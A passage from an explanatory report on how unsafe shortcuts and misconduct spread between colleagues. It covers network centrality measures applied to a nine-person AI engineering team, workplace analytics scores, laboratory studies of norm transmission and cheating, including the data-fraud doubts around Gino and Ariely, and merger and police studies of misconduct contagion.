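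They also prove that if people pass news on often enough and for long enough, anyone who counts how often they hear news from each colleague will get the right ranking. Staff might therefore be able to name good spreaders without seeing a map of the network. But the model covers only information that people believe as soon as they hear it, so it fits the spread of knowledge about a shortcut better than the decision to use one, which may depend on trust in whoever recommends it.

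### Burt's constraint

The sociologist Ronald Burt approached the problem from the receiving end. If all of a person's contacts talk to one another, they will mostly pass on the same news. Burt's constraint measures this redundancy:

constraint(i) = Σ [p(i, j) + Σ p(i, k) p(k, j)]².

The outer sum runs over i's contacts j, and the inner sum over the other people k through whom i is linked to j. p(i, j) is the share of i's ties, or of i's time, that goes to j. E's ties are split equally between D and F, who have no tie to each other, so E's constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A third of A's ties go to B, and A is also linked to B through C and D, so B contributes (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/12)², or about 0.28. C contributes the same and D slightly more, so A's constraint is 0.87.

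A low constraint score indicates a broker, someone who hears from groups that don't communicate with each other. Managers usually look for brokers because they tend to have new ideas, but those ideas can include ways around a slow test. Constraint doesn't measure whether anyone will adopt an idea.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table gives the scores for A, D and E. F scores the same as D, and everybody else the same as A.

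| Measure | A | D | E | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 4 | 2 | D and F |
| Closeness | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 | E |
| Betweenness | 0 | 15 | 16 | E |
| Eigenvector (D = 1) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.63 | D and F |
| Katz–Bonacich (q = 0.25) | 3.75 | 4.5 | 2.75 | D and F |
| Diffusion (q = 0.31, T = 4) | 3.9 | 4.7 | 2.9 | D and F |
| Constraint (low = broker) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.50 | E |

Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, argues that each measure rests on a hidden assumption about how things move through a network. A measure is useful only if its assumptions match the flow being studied. Borgatti classifies flows by the routes they can take and by how they spread. Some things follow only shortest paths, while others wander and may return to people they have already reached. A parcel is in only one place at a time, whereas people who pass on gossip still know it and usually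 tell one listener at a time. A message in an open channel reaches many people at once.

Betweenness counts only the shortest paths between people, but an unsafe shortcut doesn't have to follow them. Someone who passes a shortcut on still has it, so it can spread from one person to another over lunch or to many people at once through Slack. This doesn't undermine E's betweenness of 16, because every route between the two groups, long or short, goes through E. In most companies there are other routes, and betweenness can then be misleading about who hears what.

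The measures disagree about E mostly because some count repeats and others don't. Suppose everyone tells all their contacts, and the news stops after two steps. News that starts with D produces 15 hearings but reaches only five colleagues, because A, B and C tell one another and D hears it back four times. News that starts with E produces 10 hearings and reaches all eight colleagues. Diffusion centrality counts hearings, so it ranks D above E, although E's news reaches more people. Counting repeats makes sense if people become more convinced each time they hear something, as in DeGroot's model, but not if they adopt a shortcut the first time they hear of it.

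Complex contagion depends on how many different contacts have adopted a practice, and none of these measures counts that.

### What E can spread and what E can stop

Under simple contagion with certain adoption, E is the most important person in the team. A shortcut that starts with E reaches everyone in two steps, compared with three for D and four for A. E is also the best person to remove. If E leaves, only 12 of the 28 pairs among the remaining eight people are still linked, directly or through others, compared with 13 if D leaves and all 28 if A leaves.

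E spreads a shortcut to more colleagues than D does only if each tie has more than about a 74% chance of ever carrying it. At 50%, a shortcut that starts with D reaches 3.56 colleagues on average, compared with 3.25 for E and 3.23 for A, because E has only two ties and may fail to pass it to anyone. In either case, E is still the best person to remove to keep a shortcut from crossing between the groups.

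When everybody needs two adopting contacts before taking up a shortcut, E's position blocks the spread instead of helping it. A shortcut that starts with A and B already stops at E, so removing E would not change how far it spreads. E's high betweenness score could therefore lead a manager to monitor someone who would not take the shortcut.

The earlier joint project adds three ties (C–F, D–F and D–G), which let the shortcut spread past E. E's betweenness is then zero, because D and F no longer need E to reach each other. So E's betweenness is highest when the practice can't get past E, and lowest when it can spread to everyone.

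But E is important as one of the first users. If A, E and G all start using the shortcut, D and F each have two contacts who use it, so they adopt it too, and the rest follow a step later. The only groups of three that can convert the whole team this way are those made up of E, one person from A, B and C, and one person from G, H and I. A newcomer in E's position who brings the shortcut from a previous employer could therefore do a lot to spread it, even though that person would never have adopted it from D alone.

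Stopping a practice may also depend on powers the map doesn't show. A release reviewer with two ties can block a launch that an engineer with 30 ties usually can't. Warnings also spread through the same ties as shortcuts, so removing E would keep the evaluators from hearing that skipping a test had caused problems in training.

### Choosing several people at once

A company that wants to act on more than one person has to choose them as a group, not just take the top names from a ranking. Borgatti called this the key-player problem in a 2006 paper and separated two versions. One is to find the group whose removal would most break up the network, and the other is to find the group best placed to reach everybody else.

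Suppose the company can move two people off the team to stop a shortcut from spreading. E has the highest betweenness, and D and F tie for second, so going by the ranking, it would move E and either D or F. Removing E and D leaves A, B and C in one group and F, G, H and I in another, with 9 of the remaining 21 pairs still linked. Removing D and F leaves only 6 pairs linked, because it separates A, B and C from G, H and I and isolates E. E is the best single person to remove, but the best pair is D and F. D's score of 15 comes entirely from connecting A, B and C to E and the people beyond E, so removing D adds little once E is gone.

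D and F are also the best pair for spreading a safer habit by simple contagion, because each of the other seven people has a tie to one of them. E and D would reach only four people in the first step. Choosing by degree happens to give the right pair in this team, but it could easily fail in a larger one, where the two people with the most ties might be in the same group and share most of their contacts. *keyplayer*, an article on software for finding influential groups, warns that the most central individuals don't necessarily form the most central group.

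If people adopt only after two of their contacts have, D and F are a poor choice of first users because they would convert only E, for a total of three users. Starting with A and B would lead to four users. A and E do best, with five, because D adopts after both of them, and then B and C follow.

Ballester and colleagues define the key player differently, as the person whose removal changes the group's total activity most. In the example of engineers who encourage one another to cut corners, the team cuts about 43 corners a week. Removing D lowers the total by 39%, removing A by 32%, and removing E by 26%. These figures include the corners that the removed person used to cut. Removing E has the smallest effect because most of the encouragement happens inside the two groups.

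### Direction and weight

These calculations treat all ties as equal and two-way, but many ties at work are neither. Suppose information passes from D to E and from E to F, but not back. A shortcut that starts with A can still reach everybody, while one that starts with G reaches only the four evaluators. G then has no ordinary closeness value, because without a path from G to the training group there is no distance to add up.

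Analysts also have to decide which way the arrows in the network point. If a survey asks staff whom they go to for advice, influence mostly runs from the adviser to the person advised. If an analyst read the arrows backwards, a newcomer who named ten advisers would look like a leading spreader.

Tie weights matter most for bridges. If each of E's two ties has a 50% chance of passing on a piece of news, the news gets from D to F 25% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, it gets through 1% of the time. E's ordinary betweenness is 16 in both cases. *Centrality in valued graphs* (Freeman, Borgatti and White, 1991) developed a version for weighted ties based on how much can flow through them. In diffusion centrality, each tie can have its own probability, which can differ by direction.

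### How workplace software scores influence

Companies can buy such scores. Microsoft offers an influence score in Viva Insights, its workplace analytics service, based on how often a person exchanges emails, meetings, calls and chats with colleagues. It describes the matching rank as a measure of how well connected someone is to other well-connected people, which is the idea behind eigenvector centrality. A high score is supposed to indicate greater potential to drive change. SWOOP Analytics measures influence by the size of a person's network, which is their degree. One reply or like is enough to make a connection, and further activity between the same two people doesn't raise the score.

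Both kinds of score would probably rank E last, but other metrics from the same industry would rank E first. For example, Microsoft also counts a person's "diverse ties", contacts who have few links to that person's other contacts, an idea close to the one behind Burt's constraint. Both of E's ties appear to qualify. The labels can also be misleading. Microsoft's *Network Analysis*, a guide to sample code, describes people with high closeness as "well-connected individuals", but in the nine-person team the person with the highest closeness has the fewest ties.

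Windmill's *Organizational Health* describes a tool that maps connections between staff using meetings, messages, code reviews, tasks and documents. Its "Centrality" score gives more weight to ties with well-connected people. Its "Bridge" score is the share of shortest paths that pass through a person, and Windmill treats anything above 10% as a major bridge. E lies between 16 of the 28 pairs of colleagues, or 57%. According to the documentation, someone can be a strong bridge without being highly central, and E fits that description well.

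Windmill doesn't show ties that fall below a strength threshold. If E speaks to D only occasionally, the link between their groups may vanish from the map, though one conversation is enough to pass on an easy shortcut. An administrator can also hide contractors, who may carry habits between teams. Windmill measures how much people interact but doesn't show what they wrote, so a reviewer who rejects ten changes that disable safety tests can look the same as one who approves all ten.

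The results also depend on what counts as a tie. In Microsoft's *Create change management queries*, two people are connected if they had a one-to-one meeting or an unscheduled call within four weeks, if both attended a qualifying meeting, or if each sent the other a message. Chats with more than eight participants and emails with more than 18 don't count. Under these rules, an executive could have no tie to most colleagues even if they all read the executive's posts in a large open channel.

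The same Microsoft tool helps managers identify groups that have few ties to outsiders. For each person, it subtracts the number of ties inside the group from the number outside and divides by the person's total ties. It then averages the results over the group. The score runs from −1, when all ties are internal, to +1, and Microsoft says a group below −0.67 may be at risk of becoming siloed. If E counts as an outsider, the training group scores −0.875. The joint project's three ties would raise that to −0.625, just outside the warning range, but they would also allow a complex contagion to pass through.

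## Laboratory experiments on the spread of norms and dishonesty

Even a complete map of ties cannot show whether two colleagues who skip the same safety step copied each other, shared a deadline, or became friends because they already worked the same way. An experimenter can isolate the copying by randomly assigning what each person sees. If people assigned to watch somebody cut a corner go on to cut more corners than people assigned to watch nothing, the example caused the difference.

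Experimenters usually get this certainty by simplifying. They mostly study strangers who meet once, have little to lose and answer to no manager.

### A norm that outlives its founders

In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published a test of whether a group would keep an arbitrary belief after everyone who started it had left. Small groups watched a point of light in a dark room. The light was still, but the darkness made it seem to drift. Each person said aloud how far it had moved. Without interference, a group settles on a shared estimate, called its natural norm. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates, who secretly worked for the experimenters and reported exaggerated distances. They then replaced the members one at a time until no confederates remained and newcomers were learning only from earlier newcomers.

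*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) reports a study with six conditions. In the two control conditions, one person or a group of three judged the light without confederates. In the other four, group size ranged from two to four and the number of confederates from one to three.

Newcomers at first went along with the exaggeration, and it survived for several generations after the last confederate had left. But in all four conditions with confederates, the estimates fell sharply towards the natural norm. Each newcomer seems to have moved the estimate a little closer to what they saw. These small corrections add up quickly. If every newcomer keeps 80% of the exaggeration they hear, 33% remains after five newcomers and 11% after ten.

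After planting false estimates in their experiment, Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief, so a lasting tradition must have some other value to the people who keep it. Weick and Gilfillan later planted strategies for solving a task. Participants passed on an effective strategy intact for many generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one.

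These results offer AI companies only limited reassurance. Unlike the exaggerated estimates, an unsafe shortcut is useful because it saves time, so newcomers have little reason to correct it. The full safety procedure is more like the complicated strategy. If it is slow and rarely turns up a problem, each group of new staff may drop a little more of it, even if nobody argues against it. In a company growing as fast as French-Owen's OpenAI, generations of staff would pass quickly. A written procedure or a required review could slow the decay, but Jacobs and Campbell's groups had neither.

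### Watching someone cheat

Someone who watches a colleague get away with cheating might change their own behaviour for several reasons. They may decide that the risk of getting caught is lower than they had thought, which should make them cheat more. Seeing the cheating may remind them of their own standards, which should make them cheat less. Or it may change their idea of how people like them behave, in which case their response should depend on who cheated.

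*Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) reported two experiments designed to tell these explanations apart. The first involved 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University, in 12 sessions of about 15 minutes. Each student received $10 in an envelope and a sheet of 20 number puzzles. They had five minutes to solve the puzzles, which was too short for anyone to finish. They could keep 50 cents for each puzzle they solved and had to return the rest.

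In the control condition, the experimenter checked the answers. In the second condition, students counted their correct answers, shredded the worksheet and returned the unearned money without any check. The other two conditions added an actor to the second. After about a minute, he stood up, announced that he had solved everything, shredded his sheet and left with the full $10. He wore a plain T-shirt in one condition and, to mark him as an outsider, a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt in the other.

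Students who could shred their work claimed over 50% more correct answers than those in the control condition. They claimed even more after watching the actor in the plain T-shirt cheat, but fewer after watching the apparent outsider cheat. Nine of 37 students (24.3%) who saw the insider cheat claimed a perfect score, compared with one of 28 (3.6%) who saw the outsider cheat. If students had cared only about the risk of getting caught, watching either actor should have increased cheating.

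The second experiment tested the effect of a reminder about cheating on 92 business students. The actor merely asked aloud whether it was OK to cheat, and the experimenter replied that the students could do whatever they wanted. Students who heard the question claimed fewer correct answers than students who could cheat but had not heard it, though more than students whose answers the experimenter checked.

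Taken at face value, these results suggest that a shortcut should spread more easily within a company than from a rival, and that asking openly whether to skip a test might make people less likely to skip it. But the design is weaker than the number of students implies, because the researchers assigned conditions to whole sessions. Each condition had only about three sessions in the first experiment and two in the second. One loud student could have affected everybody in the room, yet the main statistical tests treated students in the same session as independent. The researchers found no significant differences between sessions, but with so few sessions they could easily have missed some.

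### Doubts about the data

A more serious problem is that investigators have found evidence of false data in other work by two of the three authors. The first case was a 2012 paper that Gino and Ariely wrote with three colleagues. It claimed that people lie less on a form if they sign an honesty declaration at the beginning instead of the end. In 2021, the academics who write the blog Data Colada concluded that somebody had faked the data for one of the paper's experiments, which used an insurance company's customers. The paper's authors agreed that the data appeared fraudulent, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Big Study About Honesty*. Ariely, the only one who had dealt with the insurer, denied faking anything and implied that the company was responsible. The journal later retracted the paper.

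Data Colada later published evidence of fraud in four papers Gino co-authored. One was the same 2012 paper, but the evidence concerned a different experiment. Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university. Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that the judge stressed he had not determined whether she committed misconduct. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) reported in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that Gino has since asked him to reconsider one claim. Harvard's counterclaim for defamation was still pending at the end of November.

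Ariely's second retraction came on 2 September 2026, for a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination. The blog's three writers, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, had analysed data files that Ariely sent to another researcher in 2006. Their *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) reports that 18 of the 20 people in one condition had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of three proofreading tasks. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart. Ariely has said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

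According to Retraction Watch, another journal issued an expression of concern in 2024 about whether the results of Ariely's 2008 paper on dishonesty could be replicated. For their 2009 experiments, Gino and colleagues had drawn on that paper's idea that moral reminders reduce cheating, and they presented their second experiment as confirming some of its findings.

The 2009 paper is not among the four in Data Colada's case against Gino, but its data aren't available, so nobody can check them as Simonsohn and his colleagues checked the procrastination study. Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* records what the co-authors know about where the paper's data came from. In it, Ayal says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, while Ariely says he doesn't know. Neither ever had the raw data. The published percentages agree with the published test statistic, but invented numbers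 could too. It seems safest to give the paper no weight as evidence and ask whether other researchers have found the same thing.

### Evidence from other teams

Ayal stands by the main finding and lists three studies he regards as conceptual replications, meaning that they test the same idea in a different way. They vary in how closely they match the original.

The oldest study, by Cialdini and colleagues (1990), can't be a replication, because it came out 19 years before the 2009 paper, and it didn't compare insiders with outsiders. People watched a confederate either litter or walk past without littering, in a place that was already clean or dirty. Ayal says that people who saw someone litter littered less in the clean place and more in the dirty one. The 2009 paper, which he co-wrote, described the opposite result. Ayal's later account fits the theory behind the study better, since one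 piece of litter in a clean place draws attention to how careful everybody else has been. If that account is right, one person's bad example may have little effect, or even backfire, where most people visibly keep to the standard.

Aksoy and Palma (2019) found that people cheated most when they were anonymous. Among those whose behaviour was visible to others, people cheated more in front of members of their own group than in front of outsiders. This supports the idea that group membership matters, but it concerns who is watching, not whom the participant has seen cheat. The closest study to that second question is Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall (2022), which found that people behaved less morally after seeing a member of their own group do so, provided the behaviour was not too extreme, and more morally after seeing an outsider behave badly. On an AI development team, people may therefore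 be more likely to imitate a colleague who trims a test suite than one who deletes it.

*Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, by Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), found that closeness to peers can spread good behaviour as well as bad. Participants made repeated choices after seeing whether their peers had followed a norm of generosity. Those who didn't feel close to their peers copied violations but ignored good behaviour, so compliance fell quickly. Those who felt close to them copied both, and the decline stopped. A member of a tightly knit engineering team might therefore pick up a shortcut from one colleague but drop it because of another's advice or example. In a large company chat among near-strangers, people may notice skipped steps but not completed ones.

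### Clustered networks and committed minorities

These experiments test how one person responds to a few others. Damon Centola, who developed the theory of complex contagion with Michael Macy, also ran experiments on whole networks.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) placed volunteers in online health communities and gave each a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". Some communities had clustered ties, so that a person's buddies were often one another's buddies. Others had random ties, with the same number per person. When a buddy registered for a health forum, the volunteer received a notice. Registration spread further and faster through the clustered networks, and people were more likely to register if they had received notices about more than one buddy.

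Because volunteers couldn't choose their buddies, homophily can't explain the result. But the theory is about risky or burdensome steps, and registering for a forum is hardly either. Repeated confirmation would probably matter more when an engineer could be blamed for a bad release, though the experiment didn't test this. The volunteers also didn't talk to one another. In a company, one colleague who argues persuasively that a test is pointless might have as much influence as several who silently skip it.

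In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) studied how a settled convention changes. Members of online groups met in changing pairs and earned money when both gave a pictured face the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The group kept its old name when there were too few confederates, but above a critical share, still a minority, the confederates could bring the whole group over to the new name.

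The players had no reason to prefer one name to the other, apart from the money they earned by matching. But people can have reasons to run or skip a safety step whatever their colleagues do, such as a belief that the full evaluation prevents harm, or a deadline. A company therefore can't use the critical share in the naming game to estimate how many determined corner-cutters it can tolerate. The experiment does suggest that their number could grow gradually with little visible effect before a sudden change, as in Granovetter's crowds. It also suggests that a committed minority could bring back a lapsed safety step, particularly if colleagues need to coordinate on whether to do it.

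### Shortcuts inherited through code

Engineers can also learn what is acceptable from earlier engineers' work, without seeing or hearing from anybody. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for accumulated shortcuts in code that save time now but make the code harder to change later.

*The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (Levén, Broman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether developers add more technical debt when the code they inherit already contains a lot of it. The title refers to a theory in criminology that visible disorder, such as a broken window, invites more disorder. Earlier research had found that new flaws in code tend to appear near old ones, but this might only be because some parts of a program are hard to write, or because the teams working on them are always in a hurry.

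The researchers recruited 29 developers, largely through their own contacts and local companies in Gothenburg, Sweden. They asked each developer to extend two small programs, one for booking rooms and the other for commuter tickets. One program was clean, and in the other the researchers had put poor variable names and duplicated code wherever they could. They randomized which program was messy and which came first. Both programs could be extended without adding technical debt. Seven developers submitted only one task, which left 51 submissions.

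Developers wrote worse code in the messy program. The researchers estimate that someone with ten years of experience was about twice as likely to duplicate logic there instead of reusing it, and about 5.6 times as likely to give a new variable an uninformative name. The second ratio is so high partly because developers rarely chose bad names in the clean program. Experience made little difference to either result. SonarQube, a tool that scans code for flaws, also found more new problems in the work on the messy program, although the uncertainty range for this effect came close to including zero. The messy program had no clear effect on documentation, on whether developers finished the task or on how long they took.

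There are at least two possible explanations. Developers may have imitated what they saw, which isn't always careless, since consistent code is easier to read, or the mess may have led them to take less care in general. The SonarQube result favours the second explanation, because that measure left out duplicated code, which the researchers assessed by hand. However, that result is the least certain of the three positive results.

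Developers who had duplicated validation logic rated their own submissions lower, so they probably knew they had taken a shortcut. Bad variable names had no clear relation to the ratings, although the estimates are imprecise. If some developers picked up the naming habit without noticing, a company that asks engineers to report their shortcuts would miss the ones they no longer see as shortcuts.

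The messy code changed how the developers themselves worked, which a weak default in a shared testing script does not do. Similarly, an engineer who opens an evaluation suite with half its checks switched off may feel less need to write careful checks for the next model.

Generalizing from bad variable names to missing checks is a big step, because a bad name inconveniences the next programmer, while a missing check may let a dangerous model through. The developers also knew that no colleague would review or maintain their code, and 17 of the 29 had less than five years of professional experience. The researchers planted flaws in the messy program wherever they would fit, which probably made it worse than most real code. Still, the participants were doing something close to their normal work, and the data, tasks and analysis are public, so others can check the results.

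### Managers and higher stakes

None of these experiments includes a manager, which is often the most important omission when applying them to a company. A manager can stop a shortcut with one message, or make it normal by praising a team that used it to ship early. Neither response has an equivalent in a naming game or an online code editor. The effect of a colleague's example might disappear when a manager enforces the procedure, or grow when the manager ignores violations.

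It is also unclear whether the small stakes make these experiments overstate or understate copying among engineers. A student who kept a few extra dollars risked little, while an engineer who skips a safety step could lose their job, which should discourage copying. But an engineer who insists on the step could delay a launch and lose a promotion, a pressure none of the students faced. Familiarity could also increase or reduce copying. Colleagues know whose judgement to trust, so a respected engineer might influence them far more than an unfamiliar actor could, while a colleague known for carelessness might not influence them at all.

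An AI company could run a more realistic experiment, on engineers with real deadlines, reviewers and managers, without encouraging anything unsafe. It could randomly choose half of the teams whose safety tests are in poor condition, repair their tests, and count how many tests engineers in each half disabled or shortened over the following months. If the teams with repaired tests disabled or shortened fewer, the condition of the tests they inherited would be the likely cause. The company would have to keep the two halves from sharing test code, or the repairs could spread to the other teams.

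## Personnel records: does misconduct pass between colleagues?

Customer complaints and disciplinary files record what people did in real jobs, where they had managers and could damage their careers, unlike participants in the laboratory experiments. But their colleagues weren't randomly assigned. Two financial advisers in the same office may both be dishonest because one taught the other, because the firm hired both for the same qualities, or because it rewards both for selling unsuitable products. Researchers have therefore looked for events, such as company mergers, that gave employees new colleagues they hadn't chosen.

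### Friends who were already alike

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates homophily with two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured. Their injuries also change their weight. A researcher who doesn't know about the injuries could easily conclude that one friend's weight gain caused the other's.

The same thing can happen with a safety step. Suppose half of a company's engineers are hurried and half are careful. Hurried engineers skip a certain test in 50% of months and careful ones in 10%, and nobody influences anybody. Four in five of each engineer's friends are the same type as the engineer. If a friend skipped the test this month, there is an 83% chance that the friend is hurried, and so a 70% chance that the engineer is too. The engineer then has a 38% chance of skipping the test (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 ×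 10%), compared with about 27% if the friend ran it. A friend who skips the test therefore seems to make an engineer 43% more likely to skip it, although the true effect is zero.

Timing helps to rule out the effect of a passing deadline, but not of hurry that lasts. Engineers who are hurried in March are still hurried in April, so a friend's behaviour in March predicts an engineer's behaviour in April just as well. The gap disappears only if the researcher compares engineers who are equally hurried, and personnel files rarely record who is hurried.

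*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that the problem is general, because data on ties and behaviour can't separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. One popular way round this uses friendships that only one person reports. If A names B as a friend but B doesn't name A, B presumably influences A more than A influences B, whereas similarity should look the same from both sides. Shalizi and Thomas give simple examples in which such a difference doesn't show that influence is the cause.

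They also describe the opposite mistake, taking imitation for character. Suppose several engineers from Meta sit together and copy a shortcut that one of them invented. An analyst might conclude that people from Meta tend to cut corners, even if their background has nothing to do with it.

Even a researcher who has ruled out homophily and shared deadlines faces what Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the reflection problem. A team's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so the two move together, like a person and their mirror image. The researcher can't tell from that alone whether the team's behaviour influences its members or just reflects what they do.

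Suppose each engineer has a habit, meaning the share of tests they would skip if they worked alone. In a team whose habits average 10%, an engineer with a habit of 5% skips 15% of tests, one with a habit of 15% skips 25%, and the team skips 20% overall. Engineers may be copying one another, each adding half of the team's current average to their own habit. Or badly trained colleagues may write code that is hard to test, which adds 10 percentage points to everyone's rate whether or not those colleagues skip anything now. Both explanations fit these numbers, but persuading one engineer to run more tests would change what the others do only if engineers copy one another.

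*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) measured how large these errors can be. The researchers studied how a mobile app spread among 27.4 million users of an instant messaging service. They compared users whose contacts had adopted the app with users who had no such contacts but, judging by their recorded traits and behaviour, had been just as likely to have them. Earlier methods overestimated influence by 300–700%, giving estimates four to eight times as high as they should have been. Homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

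Matching can't account for similarities that nobody recorded, so even the lower estimates may be too high. The figures also may not apply to misconduct at work, since installing an app carries little risk. Still, they suggest that a simple correlation between colleagues' records is poor evidence of influence.

### When a merger supplies the colleagues

US financial advisers have to register with a regulator, so there are unusually good records of where each one worked, when, and what customers complained about. Advisers also choose their colleagues more freely than many employees do. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) notes that a significant share of the money an adviser manages follows them when they switch firms, which gives a dishonest adviser some freedom to find a firm that tolerates misconduct.

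Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, avoided this problem by studying mergers. In their illustration, a firm with branches in Atlanta and Boston is bought by a firm with branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago. Only the advisers at the acquired firm's Atlanta branch have a history of misconduct. The merger combines the two Atlanta branches and the two Boston branches. The buyer's Atlanta advisers now work with people who have a record of misconduct, while its Boston advisers have new colleagues without one.

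The study compares advisers like these. Both groups worked for the same firm and went through the same merger, so the firm's pay, general policies and reasons for merging can't explain a difference between them. Dimmock et al. also measured the new colleagues' misconduct before the merger and the adviser's misconduct after it. The adviser can't have influenced what those colleagues did before they met, which avoids the reflection problem.

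Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. An earlier draft, *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015), estimated the effect at 38%. It covers 483 mergers from 1999 to 2011. About 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger, and a 37% increase would raise that to about 2.5%, or roughly seven more offenders per thousand.

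In one of several checks the draft reports, the researchers randomly reassigned advisers to branches within their firm 5,000 times and recalculated the effect each time. The real effect was more than seven standard deviations above the average from these random assignments. Leaving out supervisors made almost no difference, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few bad managers. The effect was similar for advisers from the buying firm and the firm it bought, which counts against the idea that people simply adapted to the lax controls of whichever branch took them in. The effect also persisted when the researchers compared branches of the same firm in the same county.

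The design still assumes that firms don't choose mergers because of conditions at particular branches that also affect fraud. It also counts complaints rather than misconduct itself. If a branch has a bad reputation, its customers may check their statements more closely and complain about everybody there, including advisers whose behaviour hasn't changed. The checks don't seem to rule this out. Even so, studying mergers deals with the main problems far better than simply comparing colleagues would.

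In an article for managers, Dimmock and Gerken (2018), in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, say that each case of misconduct leads on average to another 0.59 cases through colleagues. This gives a multiplier of 1.59, which is also the total if each case causes 0.37 more, each of those causes 0.37 more, and so on:

1 + 0.37 + 0.37² + … = 1/(1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59.

If they arrived at the figure that way, it deserves some suspicion, because a 37% higher risk isn't the same as 0.37 extra cases. At a base risk of 1.8%, you would expect 0.37 extra cases in three years among about 56 exposed advisers. In a branch with ten exposed advisers, you would expect about 0.07 extra cases.

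The article's title also claims more than the study tested. In the draft's main comparison, new colleagues count as having a history of fraud if more than 1.14% of them had committed it in the previous three years, so one offender is enough among 50 new colleagues but not among 100.

The study also doesn't show what the advisers learned from their new colleagues. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that they may have learned how profitable misconduct is, how to commit it or how to avoid getting caught, or may have adopted the branch's norms. The draft reported somewhat larger effects among advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, though the evidence for this was weaker than for the main result. Such advisers might talk more, or care more about one another's opinion.

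### Police officers who change groups

Police forces also keep disciplinary records, and officers change teams even without a merger. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes research by Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart on London's Metropolitan Police. Their data covered about 35,000 officers and staff from 2011 to 2014. They treated people with the same line manager as a peer group.

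Officers in a group share a manager and often do the same kind of work, so a simple correlation between their records would show little about whether they influence each other. But an officer who joins from elsewhere brings a record from working under another manager. The researchers used instrumental variables, a technique that here relies on the changes in peers' misconduct that come from officers switching groups. If the old group's problems don't affect the new group in any other way, a later rise in the new group's misconduct is evidence of influence.

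They found that a 10% increase in peers' earlier misconduct raised an officer's later misconduct by 8%. If both figures are relative changes, an officer with a 5% chance of misconduct would have a 5.4% chance after the share of peers with a record rose from 10% to 11%. The criminologist Ojmarrh Mitchell, who wrote a commentary on the study, told PBS that the results indicate a causal relationship.

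The estimate implies a surprisingly large effect. Suppose some outside pressure raises everyone's misconduct by 10%. Their peers' example then adds 8%, that increase adds another 6.4%, and so on, until misconduct is up by 50%. It is hard to believe that outside pressure affects a police force this much. Influence may weaken as it passes from person to person, or the estimate may include something besides influence.

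The London result could reflect why officers were moved. A merger brings whole branches together for business reasons, but a police force may move an officer because of their behaviour. If managers tend to send difficult officers to groups that are already short of staff or badly run, misconduct in those groups could rise without anyone copying the newcomer. The London result is still good evidence that colleagues influence misconduct, but the adviser study gives stronger grounds for ruling out other causes.

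Two American studies with weaker designs point the same way. Ouellet, Hashimi and colleagues (2019), in *Network exposure and excessive use of force*, used complaint records to reconstruct the networks of 8,642 Chicago officers named in multiple complaints, and concluded that misconduct may pass between peers. But in their network, two officers have a tie if the same complaint names both, so the ties themselves come from alleged misconduct, and officers with clean records are missing. McCamman, in *Peers and Professional Deviance*, found that peers' misconduct predicted officers' later misconduct in Tucson, Arizona, but homophily could also produce that pattern, as the example of the hurried engineers showed.

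### The null result from Dallas

A study of the Dallas Police Department found no sign that contact with a misbehaving colleague made an officer more likely to commit misconduct that the department later punished. It covered 3,475 officers in 2013 and 2014 and drew its network from records of more than a million emergency calls. The study counted two officers as connected on any day when they answered the same call, provided that no more than five officers responded.

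Each extra call with such a colleague was associated with a 19% lower rate of misconduct, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.197). A rough calculation from that p-value gives a 95% range from 41% lower to 11% higher. At the top of that range, three calls would raise the rate by about 38%, as much as new colleagues with a record did among financial advisers. So the result doesn't rule out a sizable influence, particularly after repeated contact.

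The definition of a misbehaving colleague makes the result even harder to interpret. A shared call counted as exposure only if the colleague committed a punished offence on that same day. In the main analysis, the effect of that exposure then faded by 5% a day. An officer might answer calls for a year with someone who had a long disciplinary record, but the analysis would treat that person as well-behaved on nearly all of those days.

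Many of the offences also happened out of colleagues' sight. Breaches of the sick-leave policy and absence without leave were among the most common, and an officer who is absent without leave is not answering calls with colleagues. The researchers left out 131 incidents involving several officers because they wanted to model individual behaviour, but those may well be the incidents in which one officer was most likely to have drawn another into misconduct.

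The study does have strengths that the other studies lack. It included officers with clean records, and officers mostly didn't choose whom they met at a call, which limits homophily. It also accounted for where they worked. Officers who had answered a call in a very poor area had a misconduct rate about 26% higher the next day. Two officers who regularly patrol the same district could therefore get into trouble at similar rates without influencing each other. The London and Chicago studies had less detailed information about local conditions, so those conditions might explain some of their findings.

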